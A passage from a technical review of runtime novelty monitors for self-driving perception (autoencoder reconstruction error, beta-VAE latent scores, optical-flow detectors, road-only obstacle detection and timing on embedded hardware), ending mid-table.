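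Maguire and colleagues also tuned the threshold to each test scene, choosing a value between 29 and 38 after observing the errors there without an obstacle. They report no false-alarm rate. The assumption behind the response is also weak, because a low error can mean a plain view instead of a safe one. Steering towards a blank wall might reduce the error until the car is very close.

### Collisions in ordinary traffic

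Two studies from 2026 separate novelty from danger more clearly than the Udacity tests do. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) monitored Apollo, Baidu's complete open-source driving system, as it drove in CARLA. On a highway, six other vehicles changed lanes and braked around it. At an intersection without protected turns, five others crossed its path. The kind of scene stayed the same from run to run, while the vehicles' positions, speeds and timing varied.

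As a baseline, Cheng and colleagues built an autoencoder monitor modelled on SelfOracle and trained it on frames not followed by a collision. It reconstructs the messages between Apollo's modules, such as detected obstacles, predicted paths and control commands, and receives no camera images. Their own method, FusionMonitor, takes the same messages but learns from labelled examples of collisions. The table also includes time to collision, a simple calculation from distance and speed. A frame counts as positive if a collision follows within three seconds, and they set the thresholds to target 5% false positives.

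| Monitor | Highway, AUROC | Highway, true positive rate | Intersection, AUROC | Intersection, true positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to collision | 0.558 | 0% | 0.857 | 35.0% |
| Autoencoder | 0.579 | 11.1% | 0.714 | 23.4% |
| FusionMonitor | 0.774 | 48.9% | 0.918 | 64.8% |

The autoencoder was little better than chance on the highway, where 5.7% of its alarms were real and 3.8% of all frames came shortly before a collision. At the intersection, the simple calculation did better. FusionMonitor was trained on collisions in the same two kinds of scene, so its lead reflects that training data as well as its design.

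The results test SelfOracle's central assumption where the weather no longer links novelty to danger, though they don't measure how a camera-based SelfOracle would perform in this traffic. Cheng and colleagues point out that a collision can arise from the interaction of several modules even when no single input looks anomalous. For example, two cars that reach an intersection at the same moment may each look ordinary.

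*Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving* (2026) examined VAD, a network that plans a car's path from camera images. Novelty scores computed from the images or from the network's internal overhead map of the scene barely predicted planning failures, while a monitor trained with labelled failures on the network's planning features predicted them well. The novelty scores were not SelfOracle's reconstruction scores, and a plan counted as a failure if it differed from what the human driver did, which need not be dangerous.

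The labelled monitor's success also depended on how the audit defined failure. When failure meant being more than one metre to the side of the human driver's path after three seconds, simpler information such as the car's speed and planned path predicted it better than the planning features did. Heading errors are rare on straight roads and common in turns, so the driving command alone, such as an instruction to turn, predicted them with an AUROC of 0.795. A turn can therefore be a better predictor of a planning error than an unfamiliar image.

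## Scoring the latent code instead of the pixels, 2020 to 2022

Every reconstruction monitor encodes the frame as a latent code before rebuilding it. Several groups kept the autoencoder but computed some or all of the novelty score from this code. They hoped to catch novel frames that the decoder rebuilds well. Some also wanted to identify the cause of an alarm, such as rain, which they could not do from a single reconstruction error.

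### Adding a distance to the reconstruction error

Denouden, Salay and colleagues (2018), in *Improving Reconstruction Autoencoder Out-of-distribution Detection with Mahalanobis Distance*, found that autoencoders sometimes rebuild novel images better than many nominal ones. They suspected that the codes of these images lie far from the nominal codes, in places where the decoder still works well. Their score therefore adds a distance between codes to the reconstruction error:

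novelty(x) = a · D(z) + b · ℓ(x, x′)

Here ℓ is the reconstruction loss, z is the code and D is the Mahalanobis distance,

D(z) = √((z − m)ᵀ S⁻¹ (z − m))

where m is the mean and S the covariance matrix of the training codes. For a code of one number, D is the distance from the mean in standard deviations. The weights a and b are one divided by the standard deviation of D and of ℓ on held-out nominal images, so neither term dominates and the method needs no novel examples.

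The earlier linear autoencoder, trained on points with y = x between −1 and 1, shows what each term contributes. If the training points are spread evenly along the line, their codes have mean 0 and standard deviation 0.58. The point (10, 10) has no reconstruction error, but its code of 10 is 17 standard deviations from the mean. The point (0.5, −0.5) has a code of 0, which equals the mean, so only its reconstruction error of 0.5 shows that it is novel.

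Denouden and colleagues trained each autoencoder on one handwritten digit and treated the other nine as novel. With the code size that worked best for reconstruction error, the combined score raised the AUROC for eight of the ten digits. The average rose from 0.917 to 0.928, but the AUROC for the digit 5 fell from 0.920 to 0.802. The gain was much larger when the code was too wide for reconstruction error to work well, as these AUROCs for the digit 2 show.

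| Numbers in the code | Reconstruction error | Combined score |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.900 | 0.918 |
| 16 | 0.827 | 0.938 |
| 64 | 0.696 | 0.937 |
| 512 | 0.691 | 0.662 |

This tolerance is useful because developers with only nominal data cannot test which width detects novelty best. Road scenes are harder than single digits because their nominal codes may form separate clusters, such as one for tunnels and one for highways. The mean of all the codes may then lie in the gap between clusters, and a novel frame whose code falls there would get a small distance. Denouden and colleagues left nominal data with several classes to future work.

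### The beta-VAE and its first trial on real drives

A VAE is trained to keep its codes close to a fixed prior, so a monitor can score a frame by the divergence of its code from that prior. The beta-VAE, which Higgins and colleagues introduced in 2016, multiplies the divergence term in the training objective by a number β. Setting β above 1 penalises every departure from the prior more heavily, which limits how much information the code carries. In favourable cases, each number in the code then responds to only one cause of variation in the images, such as rain or brightness, a property called disentanglement. If β is too large, the code carries hardly any information.

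Sundar, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Multi-Label Datasets using Latent Space of β-VAE*, tested the idea on nuScenes, a dataset of real drives. They trained one beta-VAE on daytime images and two on images with little traffic and no pedestrians. Each detector monitored a single number in its latent code.

| Change to detect | Novel images flagged | Ordinary images flagged | Training images above the threshold |
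|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 95% | 1% | 25% |
| Heavy traffic | 74% | 10% | 30% |
| Pedestrians | 100% | 0% | 8% |

The last column follows from the percentiles at which Sundar and colleagues set their thresholds. Far fewer of the ordinary test images exceeded them, so those 100 images were probably easier than the training set, and the false-alarm rates are too low. The perfect result for pedestrians is also hard to interpret. None of the networks could reconstruct pedestrians, and the novel images also contained heavy traffic, so the detector may have responded to the traffic. In scenes with very varied backgrounds, every number in the code represented the background, and widening the code to 100 numbers did not help.

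### One network for several causes

A separate network for each cause becomes expensive as the list of causes grows. Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Latent Space of β-VAE for Cyber-Physical Systems*, therefore built a single beta-VAE to monitor a car that DAVE-2 steered in CARLA. They designed it in four steps:

1. They recorded eight scenes of 750 images, with rain and brightness settings between 0 and 50%. Three scenes differed mainly in rain and three mainly in brightness.
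2. They searched for the β and code size n that best separated the two causes, training a new network for each candidate pair.
3. For each number in the code, they measured how much its divergence from the prior changed from one image to the next, and how much this change varied between scenes. They kept the four numbers that varied most across the rain scenes and the four that varied most across the brightness scenes. The two lists overlapped, which left five numbers for the detector.
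4. They assigned the most responsive number on each list to its cause, so that one number indicated rain and another brightness.

The search in step 2 maximised the mutual information gap (MIG). For one cause f, the gap is

(I(z₁; f) − I(z₂; f)) / H(f)

where H(f) is the entropy of the cause, I(z; f) is the information that a number z carries about it, and z₁ and z₂ are the two most informative numbers. The MIG averages this over all causes. If rain had an entropy of 1.5 bits and the two best numbers carried 1.2 and 0.3 bits about it, the gap would be 0.6. A gap of 1 means that one number reveals the cause completely and no other number carries any information about it.

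The search selected β = 1.4 and n = 30, with a MIG of only 0.0018. On average, the gap between the most informative number and the next was less than 0.2% of the information about the cause. The selected numbers also responded to both causes. The one assigned to brightness was the second most responsive to rain. Ramakrishna and colleagues describe their code as partially disentangled, and by this measure the separation was very slight. They cite Locatello and colleagues, who showed that a network can disentangle causes without labels only if its design contains suitable assumptions. *Out of Distribution Reasoning by Weakly-Supervised Disentangled Logic Variational Autoencoder* (2022) later added logical rules to the training to supply some of the missing knowledge.

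At run time the monitor uses only the encoder. It averages the divergence from the prior over the five selected numbers and converts the average to a p-value using 2,000 calibration images. It then combines the p-values from the last 20 frames and keeps a running total. Cai and Koutsoukos did much the same, but with p-values from repeated reconstructions of one frame. The monitor also runs this calculation separately on each of the numbers for rain and brightness. If the overall alarm sounds and only the rain total exceeds its limit, the monitor reports rain as the cause.

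### What the CARLA tests measured

Each test scene lasted 20 seconds, with the car moving at 0.5 metres per second. In three scenes, rain, brightness or both rose above the training range after two seconds. A fourth took place on an unfamiliar road, with rain and brightness within their training ranges.

Ramakrishna and colleagues compared their beta-VAE detector with Deep SVDD and with an ordinary VAE scored by reconstruction error. For each of these two methods, they also built a chain of two networks, one for rain and one for brightness, which raised an alarm if either network did. Both chains detected the changes in rain and brightness, as did the beta-VAE. The alarm came an average of 12.6 frames after the change for the beta-VAE, 12.9 for the VAE chain and 11.2 for the Deep SVDD chain, all about one second at 13 frames a second.

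The detectors differed most on the unfamiliar road, where the correct diagnosis was that something other than rain or brightness had changed. Ramakrishna and colleagues report a precision of 46% for the beta-VAE and about 1% for the chains. They compute precision as TP / (TP + FN), which is the usual formula for the true positive rate, so the 46% is best read as the share of frames from the new road that the monitor diagnosed correctly, rather than the share of its alarms that were correct. The chains scored about 1% largely because each contains only a rain network and a brightness network, and so labels every alarm as rain or brightness even when the scene is novel.

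Their comparison of design choices separates the effect of β from the effect of selecting numbers. It uses the F1 score, which weights precision and true positive rate equally, so swapping their formulas does not change the score. The last column gives the weaker of the detector's results for rain alone and brightness alone.

| β | Numbers scored | F1 | Weaker result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4 | 5 of 30 | 97.0% | 96% |
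| 1 | 5 of 30 | 95.8% | 63% |
| 1 | All 30 | 85.9% | 73% |

With β = 1 the network is an ordinary VAE. Selecting five numbers raised its F1 score by ten points, and increasing β added only one more. The higher β mattered more for the weaker of the two causes. Ramakrishna and colleagues do not report how much the scores vary across repeated training runs, so part of any difference may be due to chance.

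A small trial also used nuImages, a set of real driving images. The nominal images showed both traffic and pedestrians, and the novel ones lacked one or the other. The detector raised no alarm on 30 nominal images and flagged 65 of 70 novel ones, missing only the first five, before its running total had built up. A street without pedestrians is a fairly harmless kind of novelty, and the trial did not include unfamiliar objects.

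The search selected β = 1.1 for these images, so the best setting changes with the data. *Embedded out-of-distribution detection on an autonomous robot platform* (2021) still reused β = 1.4 and n = 30 from the earlier work when it moved the detector to a small robot and trained it on nuScenes images.

### Failure on other roads, and a detector for motion

*Improving Variational Autoencoder based Out-of-Distribution Detection for Embedded Real-time Applications* (Feng, Ng and Easwaran, 2021) tested whether such detectors still work on a different set of drives. Easwaran had also worked on the beta-VAE detector. The group rebuilt Cai and Koutsoukos's reconstruction detector and an early beta-VAE detector from *Efficient Multi-Class Out-of-Distribution Reasoning for Perception Based Networks* (Ramakrishna, Rahiminasab and colleagues). This early version scored nine of the 30 numbers in its latent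 code and had reached an F1 score of 91% in CARLA.

Feng and colleagues trained each detector once on simulated drives from Synthia and once on ten real drives from nuScenes. The novel cases were rain and hazardous motion, such as a car or pedestrian suddenly appearing in the lane. When the training and test drives came from different datasets, six of the eight AUROCs were around or below 0.5. Even when both came from Synthia, the reconstruction detector's best AUROC was 0.791 and the beta-VAE's was 0.810.

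Feng and colleagues attribute the failure to what the networks learn from single images. A VAE encodes the buildings and trees behind the road, so an unfamiliar town can change the score more than rain does. They argue that a move from town to countryside should not count as novel, because it poses no danger in itself. Selecting the most informative numbers from the code adds another weakness, because a number could drop out of that group when they trained the same network on other data.

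Single images also contain no direct record of motion. Feng and colleagues therefore replaced the image with optical flow, an estimate of how far each point in the picture moves between two frames:

1. Software computes six flow fields from seven consecutive frames. At 25 frames a second and 50 km/h, these cover 3.3 metres of driving.
2. One encoder receives the horizontal motion and another the vertical motion. Each produces a code of 12 numbers.
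3. During training, a decoder rebuilds the flow from both codes. At run time the monitor leaves the decoder out.
4. The score is the sum of the divergences of all 24 numbers, so developers do not have to select any.

The table gives precision at a 95% true positive rate, with training and test drives from the same collection. "Added rain" means software drew rain over ordinary frames.

| Detector | Synthia, hazardous motion | Synthia, simulated rain | Synthia, added rain | nuScenes, added rain |
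|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 40% | 63% | 51% | 65% |
| Beta-VAE | 41% | 60% | 50% | 50% |
| Optical flow | 48% | 96% | 97% | 71% |

The nuScenes test had 480 rainy and 480 ordinary images. The beta-VAE's 50% precision means that it flagged over 90% of the ordinary images to catch 95% of the rainy ones. The flow detector still flagged nearly 40% of the ordinary images.

Flow values are mostly close to zero, so Feng and colleagues replaced the standard Gaussian prior with a much narrower one fitted to the training flow. They also replaced the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the Wasserstein distance, which keeps training stable when the prior is this narrow. These changes raised precision for hazardous motion from 48% to 83%. However, the Synthia training drives went straight, so that category includes ordinary turns at intersections, and a car with this monitor might raise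 an alarm at every turn.

The flow detector's AUROC fell by at most 0.026 when it was trained on nuScenes and tested on Synthia, and by 0.053 to 0.064 in the other direction. This is strong evidence that motion carries over between collections better than appearance does. A threshold set on one collection may still fail on the other, because AUROC only compares novel and ordinary frames within the test collection. If every Synthia frame scored above a threshold set on nuScenes, the alarm would sound constantly even if the AUROC were near 1.

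Fog barely changes the flow, so the detector can still recognise unusual motion in fog but is poorly suited to detecting the fog itself. For fog and darkness, Feng and colleagues returned to reconstruction error and adjusted it by the image's entropy, a measure of local detail, to raise the scores of plain frames relative to detailed ones. At a true positive rate of 95%, precision rose from 54% to 71% for darkness in Synthia and from 63% to 79% for fog in nuScenes, but fell from 54% to 53% for fog in Synthia.

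### Novel frames with ordinary codes

A frozen camera is the clearest example of a failure that no single-frame score can detect. In *CODiT*, Kaur, Sridhar and colleagues (2022) made a camera in CARLA repeat one image. The VAE and beta-VAE detectors performed poorly because every frame was ordinary by itself. CODiT instead trains a network to identify the change made to a short clip, such as reversing it or doubling its speed, and uses the network's mistakes as the novelty score. Kaur and colleagues report better results than the flow detector on unusual sequences. Flow also has trouble distinguishing frozen images from normal ones, because a car waiting at a junction can produce almost no flow either.

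A single novel frame can also have an ordinary code, as the point (0.5, −0.5) did in the linear example. McAllister and colleagues had found that the codes of two real buildings overlapped in this way. Measuring divergence from the prior makes the problem worse, because the score is lowest when μ = 0 and σ = 1, and an encoder may produce those same values for an image with little usable detail. Suppose a nominal frame gives one selected number μ = 1.5 and σ = 0.2. Its divergence is 2.25. If dense fog hides the scene and the encoder returns μ = 0 and σ = 1, the divergence is zero, and the foggy frame scores as more ordinary than the clear one. Rain and brightness raised the score in CARLA, but the training doesn't guarantee that fog would.

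The monitor's ability to identify a cause is also limited. To assign numbers in the latent code to rain and brightness, developers need recordings in which they know how each one varied, so they lose part of the advantage of training without labels. The monitor can then identify only the causes they have assigned. If fog happened to change the number assigned to brightness, the alarm would wrongly indicate brightness as the cause.

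The most practical gain from scoring the latent code is still that the detector can run without the decoder. Yuhas and Easwaran (2023), in *Co-Design of Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Autonomous Emergency Braking Systems*, describe image reconstruction as slow, although Ramakrishna and colleagues' detector took longer per frame than their reconstructing VAE in CARLA. *Compressing VAE-Based Out-of-Distribution Detectors for Embedded Deployment* (2024) also credits latent scores with better detection. In Feng and colleagues' comparison, however, the beta-VAE had lower precision than reconstruction error in three of the four tests. Denouden and colleagues' combined score could still catch a badly reconstructed frame whose latent code is ordinary, but it would need the decoder at run time.

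## Small hazards lost in a whole-frame average, since 2020

A monitor that averages reconstruction error over the whole frame can miss a lost tyre even if the autoencoder fails to rebuild the tyre at all, because the tyre covers so few pixels. Such objects are common on fast roads. *Road Obstacle Detection Method Based on an Autoencoder with Semantic Segmentation* (Ohgushi, Horiguchi and Yamanaka, 2020) cites a count from Japan's expressway companies of about 340,000 such objects in 2018, or almost 1,000 a day.

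### How little a small object adds

Suppose an object fills a fraction f of the frame and raises the squared error of its pixels by d on average, while all other pixels keep their errors. The mean over the frame then rises by

Δ = f · d

Stocco and colleagues fitted a Gamma distribution to the reconstruction errors of a VAE. The errors had a mean of 0.038 and a standard deviation of 0.0099, and the 99% threshold was about 0.065. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the error at a pixel cannot exceed 1, so an increase of 0.5 is large. An object that covers 0.5% of the frame and raises the error of its pixels by an average of 0.5 adds 0.0025 to the frame's mean error, a quarter of a standard deviation. To lift an average frame to the threshold, the object would have to cover (0.065 − 0.038) / 0.5, or about 5%, of the frame. These figures are an illustration, since another model or camera would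 have its own mean and spread.

Real obstacles are usually smaller. *SegmentMeIfYouCan* gives the average obstacle size as 0.10% of the image in its own road-obstacle set and 0.08% in Lost and Found. An object with d = 0.5 that fills 0.10% of the image raises the frame average by 0.0005, a twentieth of a standard deviation. Averaging over time would reveal a rise this small only after about 400 independent frames, and neighbouring frames are far from independent.

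### From share of the frame to distance

The Lost and Found camera gives a realistic conversion from metres to pixels. *Lost and Found*, by Pinggera, Ramos and colleagues, reports an image size of 2,048 by 1,024 pixels and a focal length of 2,300 pixels, which give a field of view of about 48 by 25 degrees. An object w metres wide at a distance of Z metres is therefore 2,300 · w / Z pixels wide in the image. The table applies this to a box with a 0.5 by 0.5 metre front and a tyre lying flat, 0.65 metres wide and 0.2 metres high. The rise is in standard deviations of the frame score, with d = 0.5.

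| Distance | Box, share of frame | Box, rise | Tyre, share of frame | Tyre, rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0.63% | 0.32 | 0.33% | 0.17 |
| 20 m | 0.16% | 0.08 | 0.08% | 0.04 |
| 70 m | 0.013% | 0.006 | 0.007% | 0.003 |

A car braking hard from 120 km/h needs about 70 metres to stop. Munawar and Creusot, in *Structural Inpainting of Road Patches for Anomaly Detection*, put the distance at over 100 metres for the same braking force, which corresponds to a starting speed of roughly 140 km/h. At either distance, a box on the road has practically no effect on the whole-frame novelty score.

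The box would fill 5% of the frame at about 3.4 metres if all of it were visible. A level camera mounted 1.2 metres above the road cannot see the road surface closer than 5.4 metres, so most of the box is out of view by then, and its visible share peaks at about 2.2%. Even with the maximum d of 1, an average frame would stay below the threshold until the car hit the box.

### Scores that average less, and their false alarms

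One alternative is to divide the frame into patches and score it by the largest patch error. The Lost and Found image divides into 512 patches of 64 by 64 pixels. If the box at 70 metres falls inside one patch, it fills 6.6% of that patch and adds 0.033 to the patch's mean error, which is 512 times the rise in the frame mean.

With 512 patches, the monitor has 512 chances of a false alarm in every frame. If each patch exceeded its threshold in 1% of nominal frames, independently of the others, 99.4% of frames would raise an alarm. Keeping false alarms to 1% of frames would then allow only one in about 51,000 patches. Neighbouring patches are not independent, so engineers would do better to set the threshold from the largest patch errors in held-out nominal frames. To be detected, an obstacle must then produce a larger error than whatever the model reconstructs worst in those frames, such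 as tree edges.

Averaging only the worst pixels has a similar weakness. Suppose the worst 0.1% of an ordinary frame, 2,097 pixels, lie along tree edges and have an error of 0.3. The box at 70 metres replaces 270 of them with pixels that have an error of 0.5. This raises the score from 0.30 to 0.33, but a few more trees could raise it just as much. The best share of pixels to keep also depends on the object's size, which engineers don't know in advance.

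Per-pixel normalisation is meant to remove this background. Engineers compute the mean m and standard deviation s of the error at each pixel over nominal frames, and the monitor scores an error e as (e − m) / s. An error of 0.5 scores 49 at a pixel that normally shows road (m = 0.01, s = 0.01), but only 1.5 at one that normally shows trees (m = 0.2, s = 0.2). On a bend, however, trees can appear where the camera normally sees road, and harmless foliage may then also score 49.

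A monitor can also average the error over the road alone. The road makes up about 15% of the Lost and Found test images, so an average obstacle's share rises from 0.08% of the frame to 0.5% of the road. With d = 0.5, the obstacle still adds only 0.0026 to the mean, so averaging over the road helps mainly if the error varies much less there than over the whole frame.

The benefit of scoring only the road is easier to measure for pixel maps. Ohgushi and colleagues generated images from a segmentation network's output, then multiplied the difference between each generated image and the original photograph by the network's uncertainty. On Lost and Found, the resulting map had an AUROC of 0.81 over the whole image and 0.95 on the road alone. The road's outline came from human labels, which aren't available to a car while it is driving.

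The system therefore estimates where the road is. It divides the frame into superpixels, small regions that tend to follow object outlines, and multiplies each region's average anomaly score by the amount of probable road around it. Nearby road counts for more than distant road. This weighting raised the whole-image AUROC to 0.96 but also suppressed the score of a warning sign on a vehicle parked at the roadside.

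Ohgushi and colleagues also tested the method on 200 highway images with real and artificial obstacles. The weighting raised the average F1 score for obstacle pixels from 0.23 to 0.30, which is still low. A segmentation network trained on 300 images with obstacles reached only 0.14, but they had used the same 300 images to choose the alarm threshold.

### Rebuilding only the road

Creusot and Munawar had already restricted the reconstruction itself to the road in *Real-time small obstacle detection on highways using compressive RBM road reconstruction* (2015). They trained a restricted Boltzmann machine, an early kind of generative network, to rebuild small patches of road, and looked for obstacles where the rebuilt patches differed from the camera's. The method worked poorly on later benchmarks. In *Road Anomaly Detection by Partial Image Reconstruction with Segmentation Coupling* (2021),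 Vojir, Sipka and colleagues measured its average precision at 13% on Lost and Found, using another group's implementation.

An autoencoder receives the obstacle as part of its input and may reproduce it. In their companion paper, also from 2015, Munawar and Creusot proposed hiding a patch of the image and filling it in from its surroundings (inpainting). Their network filled in 15-by-15-pixel squares inside 50-by-50-pixel areas, guided by a similar patch from an earlier frame. They trained it on 100,000 samples of empty road, so it could continue lane markings without flagging them. It flagged a small dummy obstacle added to a video, but they report no detection rate.

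Lis, Honari and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting Road Obstacles by Erasing Them*, developed this idea with newer networks:

1. A segmentation network marks the area where the car could drive.
2. An inpainting network erases the road inside a window of 200 by 200 pixels and repaints it from the surrounding 400 by 400.
3. The window moves across the road in overlapping steps, and the system averages the repaintings of each pixel. The overlap matters because the network can recreate an obstacle that is only partly inside the window.
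4. A discrepancy network compares the photograph with the repainted road and scores each pixel.

Lis and colleagues trained the discrepancy network on Cityscapes images with small cut-outs of people, vehicles, signs and traffic lights pasted onto the road. The network had to learn to ignore the slight changes that repainting made to road texture and markings.

Vojir and colleagues built JSRNet by attaching a decoder to an already trained segmentation network. They trained the decoder to reconstruct road accurately and everything else badly, and used a small additional network to combine the reconstruction error with the segmentation output. The training also included artificial anomalies, which were random polygons placed on the road.

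JSRNet measures the error with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares small windows u and v of the two images:

SSIM = (2μ_u μ_v + c₁)(2σ_uv + c₂) / ((μ_u² + μ_v² + c₁)(σ_u² + σ_v² + c₂))

Here μ is a window's mean, σ² its variance and σ_uv the covariance of the two windows. JSRNet uses c₁ = 0.0001 and c₂ = 0.0009. Suppose a grey box has the same average brightness as the road but a texture with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the decoder returns a smooth grey surface. The squared error is only 0.0025, but SSIM falls from its maximum of 1 to 0.26. Rough asphalt with the same texture would get the same value if the decoder smoothed it. JSRNet does raise false positives on long cracks and lane markings.

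The next table shows what each part contributed. The figures for erasing come from 105 daylight images in Lis and colleagues' Road Obstacles dataset, and those for JSRNet are averages over four datasets, so the two sets of figures are not directly comparable. All scores cover only road pixels.

| Version | Average precision | False positive rate at 95% true positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Erasing, complete | 84.7% | 2.3% |
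| Erasing, without repainting | 81.9% | 2.8% |
| Erasing, with plain pixel difference | 15.3% | 40.2% |
| JSRNet, complete | 82.9% | 5.1% |
| JSRNet, reconstruction error alone | 62.2% | 19.4% |
| JSRNet, with L2 distance instead of SSIM | 69.5% | 10.2% |
| JSRNet, without artificial anomalies | 60.9% | 11.5% |

The discrepancy network did almost as well when it received two copies of the same photograph instead of the photograph and a repainted version. It had evidently learned from the pasted objects to recognise obstacles directly. The resynthesised image had also contributed little to Lis and colleagues' earlier method. JSRNet provides better evidence for reconstruction, although it too relies heavily on artificial anomalies.

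JSRNet's average precision on Road Obstacles itself was 73.9% with one segmentation network and 84.0% with a better one, roughly matching erasing. Vojir and colleagues list erasing at only 75.9%, apparently from an earlier version of the paper.

Erasing worked better in bad weather than the other methods that Lis and colleagues tested. On 55 frames from a snowfall, its average precision fell to 55%, while none of the others exceeded 20%. Its main weakness was its reliance on a predicted outline of the road. On the Fishyscapes test images from Lost and Found, the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate was 1.0% with a human-drawn outline and 99.1% with the predicted one. The segmentation network had left some obstacles outside the road, so the method could reach that true positive rate only by flagging almost everything. Lis and colleagues argue that the car will not drive into an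 area it has not recognised as road, but this holds only if the planner treats a gap in the predicted road as an obstacle.

### Counting objects instead of pixels

Pixel scores can hide a detector's failure to find distant obstacles, which matters most at speed. The box covers about 13,200 pixels at 10 metres and 270 at 70 metres. If a test contained equal numbers of boxes at both distances, a detector could miss every distant one and still find 98% of the obstacle pixels. Pinggera and colleagues therefore added a measure that counts each object separately. Their detector compares images from two cameras to classify each small patch as road surface or something upright. It found obstacles as low as 5 cm at 20 metres without a model of what roads normally look like.

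Newer work also groups pixels before scoring them. *Segment-Level Road Obstacle Detection Using Visual Foundation Model Priors and Likelihood Ratios* (2024) detects obstacles without reconstruction. It computes likelihood ratios for whole segments, using features from the Segment Anything Model, a general-purpose network that outlines objects. A distant box counts as one segment however few pixels it covers, provided the model outlines it.

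### An extra input for small anomalies

Bogdoll, Pavlitska and colleagues (2023), in *Conditioning Latent-Space Clusters for Real-World Anomaly Classification*, kept a single decision per frame but tried to make small objects more prominent in the input. They gave a VAE a fourth input channel, alongside red, green and blue, containing a discrepancy map from label-based resynthesis. They also trained it on normal and anomalous images so that the latent codes would form two clusters, which means the method needs examples of anomalies.

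At the setting with the fewest false alarms, it flagged 97% of the anomalous images and 32% of the normal ones. The map's average value was much higher for images with anomalies, but the map had little effect on the arrangement of the latent codes. The VAE apparently made little use of this information.

The test also provides little evidence about small hazards. Bogdoll and colleagues removed Lost and Found images with fewer than 3,000 anomalous pixels, which would exclude the box if it stood much more than 20 metres away. They then shrank every image to 256 by 256 pixels, which would leave the box at 70 metres about two pixels wide and four high. The normal training images all came from Cityscapes and the anomalous ones from other collections, so the two clusters may partly reflect where the images came from.

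### What still suits a whole-frame score

If a change affects every pixel, f is 1 and squared error needs to rise by an average of only 0.027 to reach the threshold in the Gamma example. That corresponds to a typical brightness difference of about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. A whole-frame score therefore suits fog, darkness or a badly smeared lens, as long as the change makes the frame harder to reconstruct, not plainer.

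Löhdefink and colleagues used an autoencoder to detect such shifts between whole datasets, according to the 2022 survey by Bogdoll and colleagues. They compared the distribution of its reconstruction quality over a batch of new images with the distribution for the training data. The larger the difference, the more a segmentation network's performance tended to fall on the new data. Collecting a batch delays the alarm, which matters less for a change in the weather than for a box in the lane.

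A vehicle could use a whole-frame score to detect unusual conditions and a road-only detector to find objects. Each would need its own threshold, and their false alarms would add up. If each raised a false alarm on 1% of ordinary frames, together they could do so on up to 2%.

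## Running the monitor within a vehicle's compute budget, since 2021

A whole-frame monitor and a road-only detector would also have to share a processor with the vehicle's perception networks. An overloaded processor delays the alarm, and a late alarm can be as useless as a missed one. In *Design Methodology for Deep Out-of-Distribution Detectors in Real-Time Cyber-Physical Systems*, Yuhas, Ng and Easwaran (2022) give the example of a car at 100 km/h, which travels 28 metres if the detector takes one second and 2.8 metres if it takes 100 milliseconds.

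### From delay to distance

A car with speed v and braking deceleration a can stop within a distance D if

v·t + v² / (2a) ≤ D

where t is the time from the first novel frame to the start of braking. At 20 metres per second and 7 m/s², braking takes about 29 metres, and every 100 milliseconds of delay adds 2 metres. If a hazard comes into view 40 metres ahead, t can be at most 0.57 seconds.

The monitor's result can arrive almost 2T after the hazard appears, where T is the monitor's computing time per frame. The monitor may have just started on an older frame when the hazard appears, and it finishes that frame before taking the newest one.

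Monitors that collect evidence over several frames take longer still to raise an alarm. In CARLA, Ramakrishna and colleagues' beta-VAE detector needed 74 milliseconds per frame but raised the alarm an average of 12.6 frames after the change, or 0.97 seconds at 13 frames a second. At 20 metres per second, a car would cover 1.5 metres during one computation and 19 metres before the alarm. If each computation took 200 milliseconds, the monitor could process only five frames a second, so the same 12.6 frames would take 2.5 seconds and the car would cover 50 metres.

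### Timings on desktop computers

Stocco and colleagues timed SelfOracle and DeepRoad, but the only computer they name is the desktop on which they trained their driving networks. Ramakrishna and colleagues ran their detectors on a desktop processor with restricted cores to imitate a Jetson TX2, a small computer for robots. Feng and colleagues used a workstation with an Intel Xeon processor.

| Detector | Input, pixels | Hardware | Time per frame | Memory |
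|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfOracle's autoencoders | Not stated | Desktop | About 3 ms | Not stated |
| DeepRoad | 224 × 224 | Desktop | About 45 ms | Not stated |
| Deep SVDD | Not stated | Restricted cores | 41 ms | 3.2 GB |
| VAE, reconstruction error | 224 × 224 | Restricted cores | 53 ms | 3.6 GB |
| Beta-VAE, 5 of 30 numbers | 224 × 224 | Restricted cores | 74 ms | 2.5 GB |
| VAE, reconstruction error | 160 × 120 | Workstation | 12.7 ms | 47 MB |
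| Beta-VAE, early version | 160 × 120 | Workstation | 7.2 ms | 14 MB |
| Optical flow | 160 × 120 | Workstation | 7.6 ms | 9 MB |

DeepRoad's time depends on how many training images it stores, and the 45 milliseconds are for 3,000.

The beta-VAE detector was probably slower than the VAE with a decoder because calculating its p-values is slow. With a similar network with β = 1, the detector took 75 milliseconds when it scored five of the 30 numbers in the code and 379 when it scored all of them, or about 12 milliseconds per extra number. At that rate, scoring five numbers takes about 61 milliseconds, which leaves only about 15 for the encoder. Speeding up the p-value calculation might therefore save more time than using a smaller network.

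The restriction was also loose, since each program could use up to four cores. Two VAEs together took 57 milliseconds, hardly longer than one alone, so they must have run largely in parallel. These are therefore probably not true single-core timings.

The memory figures differ by a factor of more than 100 because Ramakrishna and colleagues measured the memory of the running program, while Feng and colleagues' figures seem to count only the network. Ramakrishna and colleagues project that one VAE per label would need 136.8 GB for a dataset with 38 labels, compared with 11 GB for a single beta-VAE. The projection multiplies one program's memory by 38, which overstates the need if the networks can share software libraries.

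Resynthesis from labels was slower than any of these detectors. A car at 20 metres per second travels 30 metres in the 1.5 seconds that SynBoost takes to process one image.

Most of these timings were measured on small images or desktop processors, which make the monitor look faster than it would be in a vehicle. An image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels has 108 times as many pixels as one of 160 by 120, and a processor that a vehicle can cool and power may be much slower than a workstation.

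### The same detectors on a Raspberry Pi

Feng and colleagues moved the detectors from the workstation to a Raspberry Pi 3B+, a cheap mini-computer common in small robots. They then added Google's Edge TPU, a USB accelerator that runs networks in 8-bit integers. Converting a network to such integers, called quantisation, replaces each number x with the integer nearest to x / s + o, where s is a scale and o an offset. With s = 0.02 and o = 0, the value 0.517 becomes 26, which converts back to 0.52.

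| Detector | Pi, floating point | Memory | Pi with Edge TPU, 8-bit | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
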